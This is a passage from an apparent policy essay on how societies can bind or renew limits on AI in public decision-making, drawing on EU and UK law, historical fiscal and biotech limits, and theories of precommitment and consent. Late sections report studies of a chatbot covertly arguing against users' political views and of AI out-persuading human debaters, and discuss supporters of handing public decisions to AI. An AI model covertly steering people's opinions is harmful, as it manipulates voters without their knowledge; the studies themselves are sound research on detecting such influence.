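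The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) asked for a delay in November 2025. According to a summary on IPEX, a site where Europe's parliaments share documents, the Commission said that countries had been slow to appoint authorities and that technical standards were missing, which would raise costs for businesses and public bodies and slow innovation. The European Union accepted these grounds in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, which moves the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

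There was a real case for some delay, because a company can't easily show that it meets a standard nobody has written. But national governments had been late in appointing their own authorities, and then voted for a delay partly for that reason. A drafter can avoid rewarding lateness by writing a simple rule that applies in the meantime. For the benefits agency, the rule could be "Until the audit standard is ready, a caseworker decides every refusal," which would give the ministry a reason to want the standard finished.

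The Commission originally wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were available, and by the new dates at the latest. The final regulation uses only the fixed dates. This is better because nobody can now bring the duties forward or delay them by working faster or slower on a standard. But it doesn't prevent another postponement in 2027, and the early sign would be the same as last time.

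The 16-month delay also increases the number of systems exempt from the rules. Under the act's grandfathering clause, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, just before the delayed duties begin, can therefore still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting them. Under the original timetable, it would have had to start selling the tool before August 2026. Frequent updates should limit this effect, provided regulators treat a new underlying model as a significant change. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

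The omnibus redefines some duties and moves others. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. According to the preamble, AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimization has no "safety function", although the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger people. AI in machinery moves to a separate law, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028. That makes this exemption easier to defend than one with no replacement requirements.

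The same regulation also tightens the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions about what the provider intended and could prevent. Few legitimate companies lose money from these bans, but the oversight duties that legislators postponed cost more.

### Britain turns a ban into a permission

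The United Kingdom kept the EU's data protection rules when it left. Article 22 of those rules gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where another law authorized the practice.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reverses this default for most decisions. An organization may now let software make a significant decision on almost any lawful ground, as long as it tells the person, lets them object and offers human intervention if they ask. The old restrictions remain largely in place where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British benefits agency would therefore still find it harder to automate a disability claim than an ordinary housing claim. The new rules have applied since February 2026.

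A government taskforce of Conservative politicians recommended removing Article 22 in 2021, arguing that it made automating routine decisions costly and impractical. Conservative ministers put a looser version in a bill that ran out of time before the 2024 election. The Labour government that followed revived most of that bill in its own, which it presented as a way to increase growth and improve public services. Since both main parties had supported the change, a supermajority rule might not have stopped it.

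Parliament debated and voted on this change, so it was mostly made in the open, unlike Colorado's "commercially reasonable". The new text is also clearer in one respect. It counts a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone shouldn't be enough to make it a human decision. But ministers can define by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful, and Parliament can reject such regulations but can't amend them. If a minister decided that a ten-second glance was meaningful, the agency could automate its refusals without having to offer the safeguards. A drafter who wants to prevent redefinition should keep such a power away from any government that runs automated services itself.

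### Four older limits

None of these AI rules is old enough to show what makes a limit last. Some limits on public borrowing and biotechnology have much longer records.

In 1985, Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set a lower target for the federal deficit each year until it reached zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion over the target, automatic spending cuts would follow. Two years later, Congress postponed the zero target to 1993 and raised the 1990 target from $36 billion to $100 billion. The actual deficit in 1990 was about $221 billion.

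The law judged compliance by forecasts, so an optimistic forecast was an easy way to comply. Congress also moved a military payday from the start of one financial year to the end of the previous one, which made the later year's spending look lower. By 1990 the automatic cuts due under the law exceeded $80 billion, more than either party would accept, and Congress replaced the targets with limits on spending and a rule that the cost of new tax cuts and benefits had to be offset. An automatic penalty is a weak threat if carrying it out would hurt everyone, which is also why the benefits agency needs a fallback.

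Germany's debt brake, which legislators put in the constitution in 2009, did better. It limits the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit after adjusting for the economic cycle) to 0.35% of GDP. Public debt fell from about 80% of GDP in 2010 to about 60% in 2019, although growth and low interest rates helped. The Constitutional Court, which is independent of the government, also enforced the limit. In 2023, after opposition members of parliament sued, it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund.

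Legislators had already used the brake's emergency clause to suspend it from 2020 to 2022, and after the ruling they also suspended it for 2023. In March 2025 they amended it. Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats had campaigned on keeping the brake, argued that Germany had to rearm quickly because it could no longer count on American protection. The amendment exempts defence spending above 1% of GDP, so if Germany spends 3% of GDP on defence, it can borrow two-thirds of that outside the limit. It also allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment after the election because parties outside the deal would have had enough votes in the new parliament to block it.

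The limit on embryo research is simpler. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended in 1984 that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, around when the first sign of a body plan appears. Warnock accepted that the exact number was open to argument but wanted a limit that anybody could check by counting days. Parliament made it law in 1990, with a licensing authority and criminal penalties, and other countries adopted the same limit. Many scientists supported it because the likely alternative was a wider ban.

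For decades the 14-day rule on embryo research didn't constrain researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. Then in 2016 two teams reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Within five years, the main international society of stem-cell researchers had dropped its blanket opposition to going further, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days. Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which the British legal definition of an embryo doesn't clearly cover. So the rule faces pressure both to extend the limit openly and to redefine what it covers.

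In 2005, about 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. The moratorium expires unless parliament renews it, which parliament has done five times, most recently until the end of 2030. Farmers' and consumer groups support it, and Swiss farmers have had little to gain from the modified crops on offer. It allows research, including field trials. Its supporters now have to argue over newer gene-editing methods, which the government wants to regulate separately and which might produce crops that Swiss farmers want.

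### What the lasting limits had

| Limit | Clear line | Organized defenders | Cost of keeping it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets | An exact number, but tested on a forecast | Few | High from the start | Loosened after two years, replaced after five |
| German debt brake | An exact number that depends partly on estimates | Fiscal conservatives, and an opposition that could sue | Modest in the 2010s, then high | Suspended for four years, loosened after 16 |
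| 14-day rule | A number of days | Regulators, and scientists who feared a ban | Almost nothing until 2016 | In British law since 1990 |
| Swiss moratorium | Whether a modified crop is growing in a field | Farmers' and consumer groups | Low | Renewed five times |

The two most durable limits had all three advantages, so comparing the four cases can't show which mattered most. Changes over time are more informative. The debt brake and the 14-day rule kept the same wording and many of the same supporters for years, and they came under serious pressure when keeping them began to require a large sacrifice. This suggests that the size of the sacrifice matters most. A clear line makes erosion easier to see, but the deficit targets show that an exact number isn't enough if officials can meet it with a forecast. Organized defenders probably matter most when a limit has an expiry date, because somebody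 has to win each renewal.

This threatens limits on AI, because they become more expensive as software improves. A drafter can keep the cost down by making the limit narrow. If a caseworker costs $80,000 a year and decides 500 claims, each decision costs $160. Reserving all 200,000 claims for caseworkers would then cost up to $32 million a year more than using software, while reserving only the 20,000 refusals would cost up to $3.2 million more. Even if software became ten times better and cost nothing to run, the wage bill for the narrow rule would not rise above $3.2 million. Caseworkers are also likely to defend the narrow rule, though they would have a reason to do so even if it was harming claimants.

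### When refusing automation does the harm

Keeping people in charge means paying their wages. Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that it can also injure or kill those whom a machine would have served better. Lobel says lawmakers tend to ask whether an AI system is dangerous, when they should ask whether it is more dangerous than the people now doing the job. Lobel would compare the two on accuracy, access, explainability, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement and legal liability. Where AI is clearly better, Lobel wants a right to demand it and a duty to use it, and in some cases a ban on human intervention.

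Part of the argument is that people prefer what they already have, feel losses more than gains, and overrate their own performance. These biases would make any limit on AI last longer than it should. The people harmed by a refusal to automate are also hard to organize, since deaths in crashes that a computer would have avoided aren't counted separately in any statistic. A long-lasting limit may therefore still be a mistake.

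Lobel's main example is driverless trucks. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human safety operator on board, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Lobel cites a federal figure that human error accounts for 94% of serious crashes. That figure overstates the likely safety benefit of automation, because the underlying study recorded the last failure before each crash, and a computer might have failed in some of the same situations or in new ones. Lobel's advice to treat safety and job losses as separate questions is more useful, because a law that protects truckers' wages by claiming to protect other drivers will be hard to correct when the safety evidence changes.

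Some of Lobel's other examples support using AI but give much less support to Lobel's stronger conclusion that people should be forbidden to intervene. Airliners must use automatic altitude control to fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation, but pilots stay in the cockpit and supervise it. The child-welfare study that Lobel cites found that algorithmic tools helped caseworkers, which is compatible with the Allegheny County results.

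In the earlier example of software that handles refusals better, the caseworkers' rule still leaves 1,000 more people a year with a wrong decision. The best reply is that a legislature can lift the rule by an open decision once the evidence is good enough. Somebody then has to state what the evidence is, and the decision applies to everyone. If the state instead stops enforcing the limit, nobody has to make that case, and the first companies to benefit are those most willing to break the law, whose software may not be the best.

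That reply works only if the open decision happens, and the same biases make it easy to put off. The agency's statute could force it: "If the auditor finds two years running that software makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers on refusals, the legislature must vote within six months on whether to lift this rule." At 1,000 extra mistakes a year, up to 2,500 more people would get a wrong decision during the two audits and the six months, so the legislature would need a good reason to extend the wait. The legislature should hold a similar vote on a duty to automate, since software that beats caseworkers this year may do worse after an update or a change in the kinds of claims people make.

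The statute could also let claimants who trust the software ask for its decision and keep the right to a caseworker on appeal. This would give some people the benefit Lobel wants without ending the limit for everyone else. The auditor would have to watch the waiting times. If the software answered in a minute and the agency let the wait for a caseworker grow to a year, nearly everyone would choose the software, and the ministry could describe the result as public demand.

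## Whether a bound society has consented to where it ends up

Claimants who choose the software because a caseworker would take a year haven't shown that they want automation. Votes are open to the same doubt, since a majority may renew a delegation because the software has worked well or because nobody could do the work without it. The people who set a limit on AI may also have had no right to restrict those who came after them. Political philosophers argued about that right long before AI, often using the story of Ulysses.

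### Whether a society can bind itself

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) helped make Ulysses a standard example of self-binding. For Elster, self-binding has to rely on something outside the will, as when smokers go for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes. He also suggested that regular elections might let voters protect themselves against their own impulses. Spinoza had made a political comparison with Ulysses much earlier. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000) quotes him as writing that kings follow Ulysses' example when they instruct their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law.

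By 2000 Elster had largely given up the comparison with constitutions. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who objected that people in politics only ever try to tie the hands of others. Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than the earlier view, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Spinoza's king is one person, but a society consists of groups that want different things, and no group has a special claim to represent its better judgement. Elster also came to doubt that constitutions can bind at all, because there is usually nobody outside a society to enforce them.

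Limits on AI often fit Seip's description. If caseworkers' unions and claimants' groups win a two-thirds vote for a rule that only a caseworker may refuse a claim, they give up very little themselves but restrict finance ministers, software companies and any later majority that disagrees.

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a constitution that pre-empts later consent can rest on the consent of the governed. Holmes answers that some constraints make democracy possible. People can't decide anything together until they have a procedure for deciding, and if every vote could easily reopen that procedure, no decision would settle anything. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which restricts speakers but lets them understand one another.

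This argument is much stronger for AI limits that protect people's ability to make the next decision, such as a rule that legislators must be human or that an agency must keep a working fallback. A rule about who refuses benefit claims mostly doesn't protect that ability, because a country could still govern itself if software refused the claims.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that Ulysses' wish to be untied came from a spell, whereas a later legislature may simply disagree with an earlier one. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out this objection and tries to answer it. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote for a limit, and ten years later 60 vote to remove it. There is no reason to treat only the first vote as what the society really wants and the second as weakness of will. Legislatures do panic, but Waldron thinks a delay can deal with that while leaving the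 final decision to the majority.

Waldron also points out that whoever enforces the limit may have to use judgement, unlike Ulysses' crew, who had an exact order. In one of Waldron's examples, a drinker gives a friend the car keys and tells the friend not to return them. If a child at the party falls ill and nobody else can drive, the friend has to decide whether the instruction still applies, and the drinker no longer controls the answer. A judge is in a similar position when deciding whether closing a claim as incomplete counts as refusing it.

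Kis replies that people can have good reason to bind themselves even if nobody is ever irrational. Some procedures are more likely than others to lead to correct decisions, and people who disagree about a decision can still agree about the procedure. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Kis discusses, shows how much the quality of individual judgement can affect a majority's decision. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with a right answer, and each has a 51% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person's chance is 49%.

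Kis thinks voters in a large electorate have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote almost never decides the result. Representatives have more time, staff and influence over the outcome, so Kis expects them to judge better than voters in a referendum. That seems right about representatives who study the evidence, but less so about those who rely on summaries written by the AI systems they are voting on.

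Kis's argument gives a society a good reason to commit itself to a way of deciding, but the society needs some further reason to distrust the later majority if it is to commit itself to a particular decision about automation.

### Jefferson and Madison on the next generation

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so a generation can bind only itself. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after that time. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". By coincidence, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton later estimated that half of national constitutions have ended by age 19.

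Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation can obstruct repeal, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that must be repealed. This is one of the best arguments for a sunset clause on a permission to automate.

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) that Jefferson's idea was a great one but would work badly. If a government lapsed unless people acted to renew it, a country might be left without one. If property laws expired, those who wanted to revive them would fight those who wanted to rewrite them. Madison also thought that one generation could fairly pass obligations to the next, as long as the burdens didn't exceed the benefits. People inherit improvements as well as debts, and a debt taken on to repel an invasion benefits people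 who aren't yet born.

Madison's solution was tacit assent, by which people count as accepting established laws unless they explicitly object. He argued that even majority rule depends on it, because new members of a society never voted to let the majority bind them. Without tacit assent, each would have to agree to majority rule on coming of age.

Jefferson's argument is weak against a four-year authorization. If the adults in his example died at a steady rate, newcomers would replace only about 14% of them in four years, so most of the people living under the authorization would have been adults when it began. The argument is stronger against an entrenched limit, and strongest against delegation that nobody can undo. Later voters can repeal a limit if enough of them agree, but a vote can't restore skills that people have lost. The objection to binding the next generation therefore applies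 at least as strongly to dismantling the benefits agency's fallback as to entrenching the caseworkers' rule.

Madison's comparison of burdens and benefits is a useful way to judge a decision to automate an agency. The next generation might inherit lower taxes and faster payments, along with the cost of rebuilding a workforce if it wants one. Tacit assent is a less useful test, because if objecting to the software would leave claimants without money for months, their silence is weak evidence that they approve of it.

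### Telling learning from pressure

Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They had unusually good reasons to trust the earlier one, because Circe had warned of the danger, the order was specific, and the spell would end once they passed the island. People deciding whether to trust an earlier majority or a later one rarely have all three of these reasons, but they can look at what changed the majority's mind.

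A later majority should get its way if it has learned something, but its choice is weaker evidence of what people want if it changed its mind because of dependence, persuasion or rivalry. One test is whether it would still make the same choice if it kept the evidence but was no longer under pressure.

| Possible pressure | Question to ask | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Would voters still renew the system if caseworkers could take over tomorrow? | A survey that asks people to assume there would be no backlog |
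| Persuasion | Would voters keep their view after hearing the best case against it? | A random panel that studies both sides |
| Rivalry | Would voters want the system if neighbouring countries kept the limit? | Support for a conditional commitment with those countries |

Suppose 58% of voters want software to decide refusals. A pollster asks a similar sample to assume that caseworkers could take over without a backlog, and support falls to 44%. Dependence on the software then accounts for 14 points of support, without which there would be no majority. If support had stayed at 57%, defenders of the caseworkers' rule would need another explanation, and they may simply have failed to persuade voters.

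People often answer hypothetical questions badly, so a result like this is only rough evidence. The causes can also overlap, because an agency may learn that its software is accurate during the same years it comes to depend on it. Voting to avoid a backlog is sensible, and the test shows only that such a vote can't establish whether people would have chosen the arrangement if they had been free to refuse it.

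The original limit deserves the same scrutiny. If legislators adopted it after one frightening news story, or because caseworkers wanted to keep their jobs, we have no more reason to think the earlier majority had learned something than to think the later one had.

One way to run part of the test comes from research on persuasion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views changed after talking to AI models with how views changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before giving their opinions. The experiment used six models and the same 12 topics as the polls, with a control group that chatted about travel. If a chatbot moves people in the same direction as a balanced discussion does, it may be helping them learn. The comparison is only a proxy, because deliberative polls can also go wrong, but it is more informative than measuring only how far people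 moved.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens, with evidence from the national auditor, seems the least bad judge of what changed the majority's mind. The ministry and its software supplier have an interest in the answer, and the legislators who set the limit knew less about the technology. Courts can check whether a vote followed the rules, but they have no special insight into why millions of people changed their minds. The panel's members may have used the same software for years, though, so they could be under the same influences as everyone else.

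The panel should therefore have limited power. If it finds that pressure probably produced the majority, it could require the legislature to wait a year, repair the fallback and vote again. The second vote would be final. Waldron's preference for delay over a veto makes sense here, because a mistaken panel would delay the decision by a year instead of overruling the public for good.

### Conditions for consent

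The conditions of a vote are easier to judge than the motives behind it. When a patient agrees to an operation, we normally expect them to know what it involves, have a real alternative, be free from threats and be able to change their mind beforehand. We can adapt these four conditions to a society.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) explains why complying with a system isn't enough to show consent to it. Meta changed how it handles data to comply with European privacy law, under which regulators fined it €1.2 billion in May 2023. Mei and Broyde think it wrong to treat such compliance as approval of European values, since refusing would have been so expensive. They argue that when software performs public functions, the people it governs must authorize it through bodies that can refuse. Their framework draws on early modern Protestant political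 thought, which many readers won't share, but the point about compliance doesn't depend on it.

| Condition | The benefits agency meets it if | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Voters can see how many claims software decides and where current growth would lead | Each bill describes only the next 20,000 claims |
| A real alternative | A drill shows that refusing renewal would leave a backlog below 100,000 | Refusal would stop payments for many months |
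| Freedom from pressure | The vote concerns nothing else, and no supplier threatens to cut off the service | Legislators have to accept the system to pass the budget |
| Power to withdraw | A later simple majority can end the arrangement and return the work to people | The agency has signed a 20-year contract with no exit terms |

Freedom from pressure is the hardest condition to meet, because no country can end foreign competition by its own vote. A vote under competitive pressure can still be some evidence of consent if the auditor publishes what the country would lose by keeping the limit alone and legislators have tried to negotiate a conditional commitment. Competition is a poor reason to drop the limit if the loss would be small, but if it would be ruinous, a vote to drop the limit shows mainly that people preferred automation to ruin.

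Entrenchment alone can show that a society consented to a limit, but not that it consented to where it ends up within that limit. Voters who approve the rule "Only a caseworker may refuse a claim" agree that software won't refuse claims. The agency could comply with 400 caseworkers, or with 40 who decide the 20,000 refusals while software does everything else. The voters may strongly prefer one of these, but they voted only on who may refuse a claim. Over time, fewer of the people who approved the rule are still alive.

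With regular sunsets, people are consulted more often, but the renewals can become another series of steps. Suppose legislators start with a limit of 80,000 automated claims and raise it by a fifth at each renewal. After five renewals, or 20 years at four-year intervals, the limit is about 199,000 (80,000 × 1.2^5), which is nearly the whole caseload. Legislators might be well informed about each increase, yet they would never have voted on whether the country wanted an almost fully automated agency.

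The reauthorization clause proposed earlier reduces this danger by making legislators vote on the total amount of delegation. But that total leaves out other features of the end state, such as who sets the criteria, whether a claimant can reach a person, and how long it would take to reverse the delegation.

### Entrenching the question

A society could combine the two devices by entrenching a duty to ask about the end state and letting an ordinary majority decide the answer. For public services, the provision might read as follows.

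1. Every eight years, voters choose among descriptions of the part software should play in public decisions. Until the next vote, no authorization may go beyond the arrangement they choose.
2. An independent commission writes the descriptions. One must show where present growth would lead in 20 years. Others must offer less automation than now, and a full handover to AI. Any group that collects signatures from 2% of voters may add its own.
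3. For each description, the national auditor publishes the expected costs and errors, the effects on different groups, and the time and money needed to reverse it.
4. Voters rank the descriptions. One wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. If none does, the present arrangement continues.
5. If the vote doesn't take place on time, existing systems keep running, but no agency may expand them or add new ones.
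6. No answer lasts beyond the next vote. If the auditor finds that an arrangement could not be reversed within five years, it must win two votes in a row before it takes effect.
7. Changing this section requires two-thirds of each house and a referendum.

Legislators would still renew individual systems every four years. The eight-year vote would cover the whole arrangement, so the three voters who were each left worse off by a series of approved steps could reject it.

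Holmes's argument supports this provision better than it supports a ban on automated refusals, because the provision protects a way of making decisions. The objection to precommitment also has less force here, because Waldron distinguishes procedures that leave the result open from precommitment proper, which aims to exclude particular results. Jefferson would presumably have liked the regular vote, though perhaps not the two-thirds rule that protects it. Because existing systems continue if the vote is late, the provision avoids most of the disruption that Madison feared.

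The provision still favors opponents of automation, because automation stops growing if nobody holds the vote, which gives them a reason to delay the vote. If automation kept growing by default, supporters would have the same incentive. Stopping growth is usually easier to undo, since an agency can automate later more easily than it can rebuild its staff. But if the software makes fewer mistakes than staff do, the delay exposes claimants to more errors.

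A bare duty to ask would also be too easy to satisfy. A government could ask, "Do you support the responsible use of AI in public services?" and treat a yes as permission for almost anything, so the provision requires several concrete descriptions and an independent author. The commission would still have a lot of influence, because voters can't choose an arrangement that nobody describes. The right to add an option by petition reduces that influence, as long as the petition process works.

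Kis's doubts about referendums also apply here, since many voters won't read the auditor's report. It seems reasonable for voters to settle a few broad matters, such as whether a person must decide refusals, and for legislators to handle error rates and software versions. The distinction won't always be clear, and agencies will probably try to label broad matters as details.

### Minorities and people not yet born

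A majority can't consent on behalf of a minority in the way a patient consents to an operation. Suppose software lowers the agency's overall error rate from 5% to 3%. The rate was 5% for everyone, but it falls to 2% for 180,000 claims and rises to 12% for the 20,000 claims from disabled people. Total errors fall from 10,000 to 6,000, while errors on disabled people's claims rise from 1,000 to 2,400. A 90% vote for this system would confirm that most people benefit, but it wouldn't mean that disabled claimants had consented.

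Kis holds that a community governs itself only if its laws treat every member with equal concern and respect. The majority rules people who suffer systematic discrimination without treating them as partners in governing. On this view, another vote wouldn't fix the agency's problem. The law should require separate error rates for each group and bar the use of software for any group on which it does worse than caseworkers.

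Some dissenters object to the software even when it works well for them. The agency could give them the right to have a caseworker decide their claims, with a limit on the waiting time. If a tenth of claimants used that right, the agency would need 40 caseworkers for their 20,000 claims. Mei and Broyde would also let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils reject algorithmic tools within their own domains. Neither solution works for decisions that affect everyone together, such as whether the armed forces use AI.

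People not yet born can't consent under any of these devices, but their predecessors can leave them the means to choose for themselves, including a working fallback, honest records and a set date for reconsidering the question. Of the four conditions, the power to withdraw matters most for them because they had no part in the original decision.

This also counts against strict limits. *Constitutions as Chains?* (Chatziathanasiou) favours a constitutional approach that isn't overly restrictive, but treats the question of which approach works best as an empirical one. Future people might reasonably resent a generation that refused better medical or legal decisions from AI for decades, or one that left them unable to make decisions without it. The eight-year vote gives them a regular chance to correct either mistake, though it can't compensate people already harmed.

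### Renewal campaigns and AI persuasion

Campaigners will use AI to influence votes about AI, and the companies that run popular chatbots may have a large stake in the result. The best evidence on covert influence comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version for those eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

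The researchers measured support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved that vote by an estimated 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect on a broader scale of attitudes, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

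The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw the subject come up. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, and their views shifted no more than others' did. Participants also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

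These results can be roughly applied to a renewal vote. Suppose half the voters oppose renewal. If covert persuasion reached all of them and won over 1%, it would add half a point to the yes vote. If one in ten of them had an open conversation and the 21-point effect applied, that would add about one point (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.0105). Either could decide a very close vote, but neither could easily produce a large majority. The open conversation would have the most effect just before the vote, since only about a third of the effect remained after a month in an earlier experiment with voters, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

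This is fairly reassuring about covert persuasion over a few weeks, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to use the chatbot. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to be more persuasive. An eight-week study also can't show how officials' standards drift over years of working beside a system.

Open campaigning is the greater worry because one side may have better AI than the other. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's views 4.6 points further than elite debaters. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The advantage over debaters given extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made the AI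 write at human speed and length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly, which could help voters if the information is accurate and both sides can supply it.

AI can also affect who takes political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, with the effect concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A campaign with a good chatbot might therefore easily collect signatures from 2% of voters. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures, so a citizens' panel that measured only opinions could miss an effect on turnout.

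The auditor could send a fixed set of questions about the vote to the main chatbots every week and publish any change in the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest such audits because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. The commission could also offer every voter a free chatbot that argues each side in turn, using the same model and the same amount of text for both. An audit of public chatbots wouldn't catch a private campaign tool, so campaigns should have to disclose their tools to the auditor and label them for voters.

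### Voting for a handover

Some people think AI systems should eventually make most public decisions. They may expect fewer mistakes, less corruption and more consistent treatment. A claimant who has waited a year for an official's decision might agree. Some go further and would welcome AI as humanity's successor. The first view doesn't imply the second, and neither is a reason to exclude its supporters from the vote.

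Under an entrenched ban, supporters of a handover could win a majority and still be blocked, which would give them a reason to proceed in small steps and hope nobody noticed the combined effect. The eight-year vote lets them openly describe the handover they want, test it on a small scale and put it to the public. If they win under the four conditions, their arrangement will have a better claim to public consent than today's piecemeal automation has.

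The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from a January meeting in New Orleans, has the opposite aim. It describes human control as "non-negotiable", calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and refers to an "influential fringe" that advocates altering or replacing humanity. It also states that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and that decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support.

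These principles conflict if voters choose to give up control. The declaration's opposition to lock-in partly resolves this conflict, because people could delegate a great deal as long as they can take it back. Its supporters could therefore argue for a ban on anything irreversible. Jefferson's argument supports such a ban, since an irreversible handover would take the decision away from everyone who comes later. But a permanent ban would also take a decision away from them. The provision above forbids both sides from making their answer permanent by law, and makes a handover harder only when it would be permanent in practice.

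Two votes eight years apart still wouldn't fully settle whether a society has consented. Waldron has objected that a democratic vote for an undemocratic policy doesn't make the policy democratic. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends constitutional precommitment against this objection, but the objection also applies to a handover to AI. Even if voters openly authorized AI rule, their children would live under a government they couldn't remove. Supporters might answer that the children would be better off, which could be true but wouldn't show that they had consented.

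To be able to withdraw from automation safely, the benefits agency would have to keep 267 caseworkers, which would use up about $21 million of the $32 million a year that full automation could save. Voters who chose full automation without paying for this fallback would probably be giving up the power to withdraw as well as the caseworkers, and the auditor should print that warning next to the option on the ballot.
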